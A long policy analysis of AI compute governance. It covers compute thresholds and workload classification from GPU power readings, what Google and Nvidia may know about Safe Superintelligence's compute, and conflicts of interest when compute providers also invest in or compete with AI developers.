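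Changes in how developers train their models may be harder to correct for. Epoch AI estimates that pre-training (the long first stage, in which a language model learns to predict text) accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute when EU officials drafted the AI Act. Developers now put much more effort into post-training, which includes the reinforcement learning described above, and at this stage a small amount of compute can have a large effect. DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 10 percent on a 2024 mathematics competition when reinforcement learning began and 71 percent after 8,000 steps. This training added only 20 percent to the compute used in pre-training, so an official who compared the totals before and after would have had no reason to expect such a large improvement.

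Epoch AI's other main example is OpenAI's o1, which in its high-effort setting scored 77 percent on a test of difficult science questions, against 48 percent for GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that the additional training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. This comparison is less convincing because OpenAI hasn't confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o, and because some of the improvement came from letting o1 reason for longer before answering, which doesn't add to training compute.

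Distillation creates a different kind of gap. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", and the student ends up more capable than its own training compute would suggest. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with about 3 percent of the compute. Rules that count only the student's training run leave out the compute used to train the teacher, which the developer may never release. Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from Behemoth while Behemoth was still in training. If a provider records a very large run that hasn't led to a product, that run might therefore be the source of a much smaller model that the public is already using.

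Epoch AI and writers from a Google DeepMind policy newsletter wrote this analysis. Google has an obvious interest in how governments set compute thresholds, but the writers do not recommend abandoning them. Developers roughly decide how much compute to give a model before training starts, and outsiders can audit the figure afterward and use it to compare companies. The writers also expect the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing first in the models with the largest compute budgets. They would use total compute to choose which models to examine, then test those models to find out what they can do.

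*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale et al., 2024) argues that a threshold should come with a mechanism for updating it. A regulator that wants to single out the largest runs would have to keep raising the threshold, since Epoch AI estimates that pre-training compute grows four to five times a year. To catch every model with a particular dangerous capability, the regulator would instead have to cut the threshold by about two-thirds a year, if the estimate of algorithmic progress is right, and within a few years it would be collecting reports from companies with a few hundred chips.

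## Telling training apart from other uses of the same chips

A customer's total compute does not show whether they were training a model or running one. To tell without reading the customer's code, a provider has to recognize the task from its physical effects on the hardware, such as power draw, temperature and network traffic. Researchers call this workload classification. The evidence that it works improved a good deal during 2026, though nearly all of it comes from machines with eight chips or fewer.

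### The rhythm of a training run

Training a large model repeats the same cycle many thousands of times:

1. In the forward pass, the model makes predictions on a batch of training data.
2. In the backward pass, the software works out how each parameter contributed to the errors.
3. The chips exchange their results, so that every copy of the model gets the same adjustment.
4. The optimizer, the part of the program that changes the parameters, applies the adjustment. This is mostly a matter of moving numbers in and out of memory, so the chip calculates less and draws less power.

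Rahman and Tajdari estimate that training takes about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens, because inference needs only the forward pass, which is about a third of the computation in training. A busy chatbot service can also draw a lot of power, so the pattern of power use over time is more informative than a single high reading. A long training run keeps its chips busy day and night for weeks, while demand for a chatbot rises and falls with its users' daily routines.

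The chips in a large training run usually wait for one another before starting the next cycle, so their power use rises and falls together. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) cites measurements of machines with eight H100s each, training a small language model. The machines spent 88 percent of the time at about 82 percent of their rated power and the rest at about 25 percent. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) shows a similar square wave for eight machines training a 70-billion-parameter model, with regular drops on all eight.

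In a cluster with tens of thousands of chips, these drops add up. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a large training cluster may shed 80 to 95 percent of its load in a fraction of a second, every few seconds. An ordinary cloud data center runs millions of small jobs with staggered starts, and its total power use changes over minutes or hours.

The exchange in step 3 also produces bursts of traffic between machines at the same point in every cycle. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that this traffic stays on the cluster's internal network, where outsiders can't see it. A cloud provider can see it because it operates the network, but anyone else has to rely mostly on power use. If a single run spans several sites, the power use at each should follow the same cycle, according to *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026). That could help link work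 a customer has spread over several data centers.

### Learning from labelled examples

In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released records of 3,430 labelled jobs from an MIT cluster of Nvidia V100 chips. They invited researchers to identify the type of neural network from about a minute of readings from each chip. Their best attempt was 93 percent accurate, and later classifiers reached 95 percent. But all the labelled jobs were training jobs, so these results are little evidence of how well training can be told apart from inference.

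In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari tested whether training can be told apart from other uses of the same chips. They made 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a large data-center chip, using at most eight chips at once. Training accounted for 867 runs and inference for 352. The other 185 included scientific simulations, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips. They recorded the chips' nine standard readings once a second, then used labelled examples to build a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of hundreds of decision trees.

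The classifier correctly labeled 98.2 percent of 30-second stretches from runs that were not among its examples. It identified 98.9 percent of the training (its recall) and mislabeled 3.06 percent of the other work as training (its false-positive rate).

Customers will constantly run programs that a provider's classifier has no examples of. In the closest test of this, Rahman and Tajdari withheld each ordinary workload in turn from the classifier's examples, and accuracy on the withheld workload averaged 97.6 percent. With examples from eight GPU models, the classifier was at least 99.4 percent accurate on the ninth, though it probably had examples of the same programs running on the other eight. When the examples came from a single consumer chip, accuracy on data-center chips often fell below 50 percent.

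These readings come from the chip itself, and a company that owns its chips could falsify them. Gargiulo and Kulp instead clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. Their September 2026 paper, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, reports on 930 five-second traces, each sampled ten million times a second. The chip ran inference and three kinds of training on each of 17 openly available language models, as well as 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their classifier first separated AI from other work and then training from inference. It was 97 percent accurate on language models that were not in its training data.

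The optimizer's update was the easiest part of training to recognize, because it left a short dip in the power with a distinctive mix of frequencies. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure every training trace contained at least one complete update, but an inspector's five-second trace of a larger run might miss it. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measured power swings that repeat anywhere from once a second to once every tens of seconds. A longer recording would solve this, and it needn't produce much data, since the classifier did almost as well with only one sample in 256.

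### Checking work against a declaration

In November, Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried a method that needs no examples of training. The customer declares what it will run, an inspector records the chip doing that work, and a detector flags anything that looks different. Scher and Thiergart had outlined the approach in 2024. They thought identifying a chip's work from its power use would probably be difficult if a state was trying to cheat, but perhaps feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code.

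Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of electric current on one H200 while it ran a small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was reading users' prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained undeclared training. When it ran continuously and raised an alarm after flagging three windows out of five, it gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

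The false-alarm result is weaker than it sounds, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours and ran inference for less than half an hour. There were no false alarms during inference, but in so short a test the true rate could be as high as about six an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would be too many if an inspector monitored each chip in a large cluster separately, because 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour. An inspector would have to combine the readings from chips working on the same job.

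An alarm means only that the work was undeclared. The monitor sounded an alarm almost continuously when the chip ran undeclared tasks unrelated to AI. The detector also flagged a training program that discarded every update and so never changed the model. Kimpson compares the alarms to anomalies in nuclear inspections, which lead to an inquiry but do not by themselves establish a violation. In the two classifier studies, accuracy falls on some deliberately disguised work, and Kimpson's check requires an honest reference recording.

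Kimpson also partly replicated Gargiulo and Kulp's study, recording 300 new traces to their design on an H200. A classifier built from these traces scored 0.933 on a scale where 1 is perfect and each category of work counts equally, compared with 0.955 in the original. That supports the original result, at least on similar equipment. But when Kimpson applied this classifier to his longer recordings, it wrongly labeled as training every window in which the chip was reading prompts. One of Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers made the same mistake on all of those windows, and the other on only 2.4 percent of them.

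Reading a prompt involves a lot of calculation in a short time, so it can be mistaken for training. A customer that used a language model to read long documents might set off false alarms at the provider all day.

### How a good classifier can produce mostly false alarms

Suppose a cloud provider is running 1,005 jobs, and 5 of them are training. If its classifier makes errors at the rates Rahman and Tajdari measured, it will flag, on average, 4.9 of the 5 training jobs and about 31 of the other 1,000 (3.06 percent), so only about one in seven flagged jobs will be training.

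Of Rahman and Tajdari's own alarms, 97.4 percent were correct. That share is higher than the provider's because 62 percent of their runs were training, compared with half a percent in the example. For half of the provider's alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.5 percent.

The alternative is to apply the classifier to fewer jobs. With the same 5 training jobs and the same error rates, the number of other jobs makes a large difference:

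| Other jobs | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.9 | 306 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 31 | 14% |
| 100 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 62% |
| 20 | 4.9 | 0.6 | 89% |

A provider can get from the top of this table to the bottom by running the classifier only on its largest jobs, which it can identify from billing records. There would then be few enough false alarms for its staff to ask each flagged customer for an explanation before reporting anyone to a regulator. This assumes that the error rates hold for jobs a thousand times larger than the ones in the study.

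Rahman and Tajdari's classifier estimates the probability that chips are being used for training, so its user can choose how high that probability must be to raise an alarm. They expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false alarms, and a provider to set a higher threshold to avoid bothering legitimate customers.

Repeated measurement might also help. A day-long job contains 2,880 half-minute windows, and a majority vote across them would remove nearly all the errors if those errors were unrelated. But the errors are probably related. In Kimpson's recordings, two of the classifiers labeled prompt-reading as training in every window, so more windows of the same kind would not have corrected the mistake.

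### Measuring a whole data center

It would be much easier for an outside inspector to install one meter on a data center's power supply than sensors on thousands of chips. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) examined whether one meter would be enough to detect training. They had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated one. A main job was allotted 90 percent of the peak power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The main job was training in some simulations and inference in others.

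Their method looks for a regular beat. Inference on a large scale doesn't usually have one, because the serving software adds and removes users' requests at every step. A training run does, but the beat drifts, since one overheated chip or congested network link can delay all the others. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a technique from sonar and the search for gravitational waves:

1. Divide five minutes of power readings into overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
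2. In each frame, measure how strongly the power varies at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second.
3. Find the path through the frames that stays on the strongest frequencies, with a penalty for every jump from one frequency to another.
4. Raise an alarm if the path's average score exceeds a threshold.

The method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, no matter how much the beat drifted, and gave false alarms in 1 percent of the five-minute windows. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98 percent of runs when the beat was steady, but only 59 percent when it drifted slightly.

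A 1 percent false alarm rate means about three a day at each data center. Kimpson and colleagues reduced the number by combining the evidence from all the windows in a day. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the combined test gave three false alarms in total. Its guarantee assumes that errors in different windows are unrelated, which may not be true of a real data center that runs the same equipment every day.

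The power meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, the method detected only 32 percent of runs. Electricity bills are therefore not detailed enough, but a data center landlord with a suitable meter might learn that a tenant was probably training a model.

Real data centers could differ from the simulation in several ways. Kimpson and colleagues based their model of training on published measurements, but they devised the model of inference themselves and haven't checked it against measured power traces. Some inference is regular, such as when a company processes a large batch of documents. The power controls of an Nvidia A100 also produce their own slow cycle of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second. A large training run with a five-second cycle would have a main frequency of 0.2 cycles a second, below the range the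 method searches, although the researchers say longer frames would extend the range downward.

The power pulses may also be missing for reasons unrelated to secrecy. Large power swings cause engineering problems for data centers and the grid, so operators have begun to smooth them. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that eliminated the pulses on a very large training cluster.

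Even a clear, regular pattern in the power readings would not reveal the size of the run. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone only weakly constrain the amount of computation.

### What physical signals leave out

The hardware experiments in these studies used one to eight Nvidia chips, so they didn't cover Google's TPUs or a frontier-scale cluster. Training on a TPU also involves forward passes, backward passes and updates, so it should leave some pattern, but a provider would have to collect its own labelled examples to learn what it looks like.

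Frontier runs may be easier to recognize than small ones. Kimpson and colleagues found that the training cycle changed the power draw of a single busy A100 by only about 0.4 percent, because one chip has no others to exchange results with. The large swings occur when many chips pause together. Rahman and Tajdari likewise found training on several chips easier to detect than training on one. These results are encouraging for the method, but they can't replace a test on 10,000 chips.

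Reinforcement learning is a more serious gap. None of the three hardware studies lists it among the kinds of training tested, and a classifier could label much of it as inference because much of the training time goes to generating answers.

"Training" is also a broad label, covering everything from a student adjusting a small model for an afternoon to a company building its next flagship model. The provider needs its estimate of total compute to tell these cases apart.

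More detailed measurements can reveal more about the model, though not necessarily what a regulator wants to know. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals to recover a network's design, its weights and users' text. Confidential computing would not remove this risk entirely, because power draw can still be measured from outside. Readings taken once a second are much coarser, and Rahman and Tajdari present them as a way to detect training without exposing the developer's secrets.

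None of these studies shows how to learn what a model can do, what data it was trained on, or whether its developer took precautions. Two training runs of the same network, one on medical textbooks and one on malicious code, could have almost identical power traces. A safety evaluation would be just as hard to distinguish from ordinary chatbot use, because both consist mostly of a finished model answering questions.

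## What Google and Nvidia can know about Safe Superintelligence

SSI has released nothing, and neither Google nor Nvidia has published its contract with the company. Outsiders therefore have to use their knowledge of how such services normally work to infer most of what the suppliers can observe.

### From Google's chips to Nvidia's

At its annual conference in April 2025, Google Cloud announced that SSI would use its TPUs for research. Data Center Dynamics (2025) also cited a TechCrunch report, based on one source, that Google Cloud was SSI's primary computing provider. It was unknown whether SSI had other providers, and the company did not respond to TechCrunch.

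Later that week, a source told Reuters that Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Nvidia had invested in SSI. *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* gives no terms, because the reporters could not determine them and all three companies declined to comment. Two sources said SSI was so far using mainly TPUs rather than GPUs. Darren Mowry, who managed Google's partnerships with startups, described the chip deal as part of an effort to sell TPUs to outside customers. Reuters reported that the deal covered "significant quantities" of chips, and little or nothing more precise about the amount is public.

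On July 27, 2026, SSI and Nvidia announced a long-term partnership. Nvidia was investing in SSI, which would also get access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of AI systems. According to their joint release (NVIDIA, 2026), the partnership would let SSI increase its compute "by an order of magnitude", or about tenfold. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) quotes SSI's own post, in which the company said the increase would come within 12 months and added, "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling."

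It isn't clear whether SSI still uses TPUs. The headline of The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* describes the deal as "shifting SSI away from Google chips", but the article reports only that SSI had relied mainly on TPUs until then. The joint release doesn't mention Google.

As of mid-November 2026, the companies also don't appear to have said publicly who owns or hosts the Nvidia systems. Sutskever spoke of "having access to a big NVIDIA computer", which could mean a machine that SSI owns, one it rents from a cloud company, or one that Nvidia runs itself. Google could also be the host, since its cloud business rents out Nvidia GPUs as well as TPUs.

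The answers determine how much of SSI's work Google can still see. If SSI keeps all its existing chips and gets the whole increase from Nvidia, those chips will provide only a tenth of its compute. Google would then no longer see most of that work, unless it also hosts the new systems.

### How much money SSI has raised

SSI's funding limits how much computing it can buy, but the public figures conflict. The companies did not disclose the size of Nvidia's investment, so the figure of $5 billion is well reported but unconfirmed. Bloomberg reported it first, and a person briefed on the deal gave the same figure to Seetharaman, a Reuters reporter. Sina Finance's *NVIDIA promises to invest $5 billion in a company* (2026) also attributes the number to insiders and describes the money as a commitment, so SSI may not have received all of it yet.

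Sina Finance puts SSI's earlier fundraising at about $3 billion, which matches the two rounds whose size the press has reported, $1 billion in September 2024 and about $2 billion in early 2025. Adding Nvidia's $5 billion gives $8 billion, the total that Singh takes from The Economist.

The data company PitchBook puts the total raised by Safe Superintelligence at $7 billion. *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, describes this as the total before the Nvidia deal, which would bring it to $12 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) also cites PitchBook, for "more than $7 billion" raised so far, and lists Nvidia among the backers, but doesn't make clear whether the sum includes Nvidia's new money.

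The lower total is better supported, because no rounds in the reports account for the other $4 billion. But SSI did not announce its 2025 round, and the terms of Alphabet's and Nvidia's investments that year never became public, so PitchBook may know of money that the press missed.

### Host, investor and chip seller

Google and Nvidia each have more than one relationship with SSI.

| Relationship | On the public record | Inferred or unknown |
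|---|---|---|
| Google as host | Google Cloud announced that SSI would use its TPUs | Google holds SSI's bills and can probably take some hardware readings |
| Alphabet as investor | One unnamed source told Reuters about the investment | Whether Alphabet saw any of SSI's research |
| Nvidia as investor | The companies announced the investment and Nvidia's "rare access" to SSI's research | What Nvidia saw, and whether it can look again |
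| Nvidia as chip seller | The companies announced SSI's access to Vera Rubin systems | Nvidia knows roughly how many systems it is supplying, but need not see what they do |

Google has probably had the best continuous view of SSI's computing use. As host, it would have SSI's billing records and, by default, some hardware readings, which should be enough for Google to notice a very large training run.

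Google unveiled its Ironwood TPU the same week as the SSI deal. According to Data Center Dynamics, a full pod of 9,216 chips has a peak speed of 42.5 exaflops, or 4.25 × 10^19 operations a second. At 34 percent utilization, one pod would take 80 days to perform 10^26 operations, the main reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order. That peak speed is for 8-bit numbers, so a run with 16-bit numbers would take about twice as long. Nobody has said whether SSI uses Ironwood, which Google designed mainly for inference. But if a customer occupied a whole pod for three months, Google would know from its allocation records alone.

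No public evidence shows which readings Google collects from SSI. SSI seems likely to switch off the optional monitoring inside its TPU machines. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b* relays a Wall Street Journal report that job candidates had to put their phones in a Faraday cage, which blocks wireless signals, before entering SSI's offices. A company that careful may well have negotiated stricter terms than an ordinary cloud customer, but Google must still know its chip allocation and its bill.

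Nvidia may know less than Google about SSI's day-to-day computing but more about its ideas. According to the joint release, Nvidia entered the partnership "after obtaining rare access into the company's closely guarded research". This is the strongest public evidence that any supplier has learned something about SSI's work that it could not get from billing or power-use data. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) calls the deal "something of a public validation" of the startup.

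It is hard to say how much validation that provides. "Access" could mean a presentation by Sutskever, a demonstration of a model, experimental results or several days with the code. The companies did not say who at Nvidia had access or whether those people tested anything themselves. Two people briefed on the deal told Seetharaman that it came together within weeks, which would be enough time for a serious technical review but doesn't show that one took place. Both companies also had an interest in making the research sound impressive.

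SiliconANGLE reports that Nvidia said SSI had reached several significant research milestones, but the joint release contains no such statement. In it, the companies say that SSI has been "quietly advancing a new research direction", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, looks forward to the breakthroughs that SSI "will discover". The companies describe a "robustly aligned" AI (one that reliably acts as its developers intend) as the aim of this research, but don't claim that SSI has built one.

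Nvidia looked at SSI's research before the deal, and Sutskever described that research as "worthy of scaling up", so Nvidia probably saw promising results from smaller experiments. Any model that SSI trains on the new systems would come later, and the companies haven't said whether Nvidia will see it. An investor can negotiate a right to regular updates or a board seat, but nothing public shows that Nvidia has either.

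Investors can also be wrong about a company's plans, or the plans can change. In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has backed SSI, expected the company to launch its first language model by early the following week. FutureSearch found that SSI had released nothing by mid-November.

If Nvidia only sells the chips, it does not necessarily receive any measurements from the running systems. That would change if Nvidia hosted the systems, or if SSI asked Nvidia's engineers to help with faults or slow jobs.

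Nvidia might also learn about SSI's work through their partnership. The companies plan to work together on Nvidia's current and future computing platforms, drawing on SSI's "unique insights into the future of AI". A chip designer would want to know how much memory SSI's programs need, how often the chips exchange data and which calculations take longest. These details could reveal a good deal about an unusual training method, even if SSI never showed Nvidia a finished model, but it is unclear how much SSI will share.

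### What $1 billion of computing would buy

Without usage records, an outsider can still work out what SSI could have afforded by using the price in a recent contract between two other companies. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*, Anthropic, which develops Claude, has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for infrastructure that includes about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs. That is about $3,850 per GPU each month, or $5.27 an hour, including storage and networking.

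At that price, $1 billion buys about 190 million GPU-hours. An H100 at 34 percent utilization performs about 1.2 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the total would be:

190 million hours × 1.21 × 10^18 operations an hour ≈ 2.3 × 10^26 operations

This is enough for two training runs of 10^26 operations, or half the compute that Epoch AI estimates was used to train Grok 3. SSI would need about 88,000 chips to use up the chip-hours in 90 days.

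The result depends heavily on the price and type of chip. IBTimes UK doesn't list the GPU models in the SpaceX agreement. If many are newer than the H100, $1 billion would buy more computation than estimated here. Older chips may rent for much less, so the table includes an assumed price of $2 an hour.

| Price per GPU-hour | Speed of each GPU | Operations for $1 billion | Runs of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
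| $5.27 | Same as an H100 | 2.3 × 10^26 | 2 |
| $5.27 | Twice an H100 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 4 |
| $2.00 (assumed) | Same as an H100 | 6.1 × 10^26 | 6 |

SSI could probably have spent $1 billion on computing before the Nvidia deal, since even the lower estimate of its earlier fundraising is $3 billion. If it had spent all its funding on GPUs at the SpaceX price, $3 billion would have bought about 6.9 × 10^26 operations, and the higher estimate of $7 billion would have bought about 1.6 × 10^27. SSI's real costs could have been quite different, because it was renting mainly TPUs, at prices that neither it nor Google has disclosed.

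These figures show only what SSI could afford. No public evidence shows that it has ever run a job of 10^26 operations. In July it said that its research had become worth scaling, which suggests, if anything, that its earlier experiments used much less compute than it could pay for.

### Why "tenfold" gives no absolute size

SSI has not published the starting point for its tenfold increase in compute. If it started with the equivalent of 1,000 H100s, it would end up with 10,000, which would need about 344 days to perform 10^26 operations at 34 percent utilization. If it started with 20,000, it would end up with 200,000, which could do the same work in 17 days. Only the larger cluster would put SSI among the biggest developers.

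"Compute" could also mean several things here. If SSI means operations per second, it won't need ten times as many chips, because newer chips are faster. If each new chip does the work of five old ones, for example, SSI could reach ten times its old capacity by adding fewer than two new chips for each one it already has. If SSI means the total operations it can perform in a year, the timing of deliveries also matters. A cluster that grew steadily to ten times its old capacity over 12 months would perform only about 5.5 times as many operations that year as it would have without the expansion.

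The announcement reveals little about how much compute SSI already has, and the reported investment allows only a rough guess. At the SpaceX price, $5 billion would rent about 108,000 GPUs for a year. If those chips supplied nine-tenths of SSI's new total, its existing compute would be equivalent to about 12,000 of them. If SSI spread the money over three years, the estimate would fall to about 4,000. It would also change if SSI spent part of the money on salaries, added its own savings, or got a discount from Nvidia.

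The tenfold increase is also only a plan. In the legal notice below the announcement, NVIDIA classes its expectations for the partnership as forward-looking statements. It does not guarantee them, and it does not promise to update them except where the law requires. If SSI's compute only triples, the public may not hear about it.

### What the suppliers have not made public

Google and Nvidia must each know at least approximately how many chips they supply to SSI, but neither has published the number or the kind of detail that other companies sometimes disclose. For example, SpaceX disclosed in a regulatory filing that the Anthropic deal covers 325,000 GPUs and that a model called Grok-5 was in training at one of SpaceX's sites.

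The size of SSI's training runs is also unknown. Google could probably estimate it for runs on TPUs, and whoever hosts the Vera Rubin systems could do the same for runs on that hardware. If SSI hosts those systems itself, perhaps no outside company has the usage records.

Test results are harder to obtain. SSI has published none, and Google would not learn them from ordinary monitoring. Nvidia may have seen some during its review, but it has not said so, and it has not said whether anyone tested SSI's models for dangerous abilities.

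Neither Google nor Nvidia has announced any safety condition on SSI's access to chips, though their contracts could contain one that the companies have kept private. Such a condition might require SSI to pass an independent test before receiving more systems, or to tell a government before starting a training run above a certain size. If the systems arrive in batches over the 12 months, Nvidia would have some power to enforce a condition because it could hold back the next batch. Google could suspend access to its TPUs, but that would not stop work on machines hosted elsewhere.

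## When the compute provider is also an investor or a rival

Some of the largest compute providers have invested billions of dollars in the developers they supply, and several build models of their own. Google, for instance, rents chips to Anthropic, has invested in it, and sells the Gemini models that compete with Anthropic's Claude. Each of these roles affects how closely a provider will want to look at a customer's work and whether it will want to tell anyone what it finds.

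### Who supplies, funds and competes with whom

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about three partnerships between them. The FTC published its findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) separately examined the same partnerships. The table compares figures for these partnerships with Nvidia's deal with SSI.

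| Provider and developer | Supply of computing | Reported investment | Provider's own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Exclusive until January 2025 | $13.75 billion by October 2024 | Phi |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Main cloud provider, not exclusive | $8 billion by November 2024 | Titan and Nova |
| Google and Anthropic | Not exclusive | $2.55 billion by October 2023 | Gemini |
| Nvidia and SSI | Access to Vera Rubin systems, announced in 2026 | $5 billion in 2026, unconfirmed | Nvidia mainly sells chips |

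Much of the money a cloud provider invests in an AI developer comes back as spending on its cloud services. According to press reports that FTC staff collected, Anthropic committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud services and at least $3 billion on Google's. The Google commitment was larger than Google's investment in Anthropic.

The terms change quickly. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) describes how Microsoft, which had been OpenAI's only supplier of computing for years, settled for a right of first refusal on most new capacity in January 2025. Microsoft gave up that right too in October 2025. Anthropic now also rents from SpaceX, which trains the competing Grok models. Anthropic has at least three suppliers, so none of them is likely to have a full record of its training.

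### What each role does to the incentive to report

A compute provider loses revenue if it stops a customer's training run. At the price Anthropic pays SpaceX, the 38,000 H100s needed to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days would bring in about $4.8 million a day, or $430 million over the run. A provider that cut the customer off halfway might lose half of that, and the customer would probably take its next run elsewhere.

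The lost rent matters less when chips are scarce, because the provider can rent them to someone else. In a document quoted by FTC staff, one cloud company reasoned that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the capacity or use it internally. Losing a major customer permanently is probably a stronger deterrent than losing the rent.

A shareholder may have more at stake than a supplier. If a report to the government cut Anthropic's value by 10 percent, Amazon would lose $800 million on its $8 billion investment, and more if the stake has since gained value. But a shareholder also has a lot to lose if a model causes serious harm, so it has good reason to raise a problem with the developer early and in private. That could well make the model safer, but the government would not learn about the problem.

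A provider that competes with its customer may be too willing to report, because an investigation that delays the customer's model gives the provider more time to finish its own. The provider can also benefit from what it sees. One company in the FTC study described a risk that cloud providers would end up "cloning" their partners' research. A customer worried about this will switch off optional monitoring, use confidential computing, or move its most sensitive work to another provider or to its own chips. The provider then has less to report, even if it never intended to copy anything.

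Google is Anthropic's compute supplier, shareholder and rival. Its interests as a supplier and shareholder favor silence, while its interests as a rival might favor a complaint, and an outsider can't tell which would matter more to Google. A regulator would therefore have trouble interpreting either a warning from Google or the absence of one.

### What a cloud partner learns beyond the hardware

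An ordinary host knows about chips, hours and hardware readings. The FTC staff found that cloud companies with a stake in a developer could learn much more:

- More than one partnership gave the cloud company access to some of the developer's core technology, which could include models, training methods and source code.
- At least one partnership let the companies exchange employees, who could spend most of their time at the partner. One company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for transferring technical knowledge.
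- At least one cloud company could use the outputs of its partner's models, and planned to train its own models on them.
- One cloud company received weekly figures on its partner's revenue.
- Another described its partnership as a "crystal ball" that would show it years ahead what infrastructure AI developers would need.

Billing records and power readings leave out this kind of information. An engineer who helps a developer train a model may know that the model exists, and roughly how good it is, months before anyone announces it. But the FTC removed many details to protect trade secrets, and the published findings don't establish whether any cloud company saw safety tests of an unreleased model. The findings also cover only three partnerships as of September 2024, and many apply to "at least one" of them, which the FTC doesn't identify.

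The staff also warned that cloud companies might use this information to build competing products. Two FTC commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted to publish the report but objected to that part. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called the staff's predictions speculation because the study was quick and covered so few companies. That is a reasonable complaint about the predictions, but it doesn't apply to the evidence from company documents about what information the partners shared, which Ferguson thought valuable.

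### How much influence comes with supplying compute

UK merger law distinguishes "material influence", the ability to affect a company's policy, from "de facto control", the ability to determine it. Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The CMA had run out of time to review the 2019 change, so it could act only if Microsoft had since gained control.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided in March 2025 that Microsoft had not taken control of OpenAI, but found that supplying its compute gave Microsoft "a high degree of influence", even after the exclusive arrangement had loosened. Microsoft used that influence to bring OpenAI's plans into line with its own commercial aims. The published decision, which omits a lot for confidentiality, gives no example of Microsoft using its influence to insist on a safety measure. But a supplier that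 can press a developer for commercial reasons could presumably also do so over a dangerous training run.

A compute provider can have influence over a lab and still not know what the lab is planning. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft was the company's largest investor and its only supplier of compute. Microsoft learned of the decision less than an hour before the public did.

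The CMA learned less about the Anthropic partnerships. Its *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) says Amazon had a right to consult with Anthropic's management and advise it on significant business issues. The CMA thought such rights could contribute to material influence, as could a developer's dependence on one supplier. It did not decide whether they did so in Amazon's case, because Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million and the two companies did not together account for a quarter of any UK market it considered. The CMA did find that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic, according to Silicon UK's *CMA Halts Google Anthropic Investigation*.

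None of these inquiries led to conditions on the partnerships. The CMA stressed that its decision on Microsoft was about jurisdiction and did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports that Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove thought the government had weakened the regulator to please large technology companies. In the United States, President Trump made Ferguson chair of the FTC three days after Ferguson's dissent.

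### Separating cloud staff from research staff

A provider could promise to show a customer's usage records only to a small compliance team, and not to anyone who builds its own models or manages its investments. Many banks and law firms restrict information internally in this way. A cloud company would have to restrict access to hardware readings as well as customers' files, and Google's access logs might not show a breach involving the readings.

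In the FTC study, staff found internal documents suggesting that several of the companies saw the investment and the cloud contract as linked, although at least one cloud company had said publicly that separate teams handled them. One company listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for the partnership.

An information barrier also can't block what the partnership requires the developer to share or what senior executives discuss with each other. If the provider's engineers work inside the developer, withholding electricity readings from the provider's other staff protects very little.

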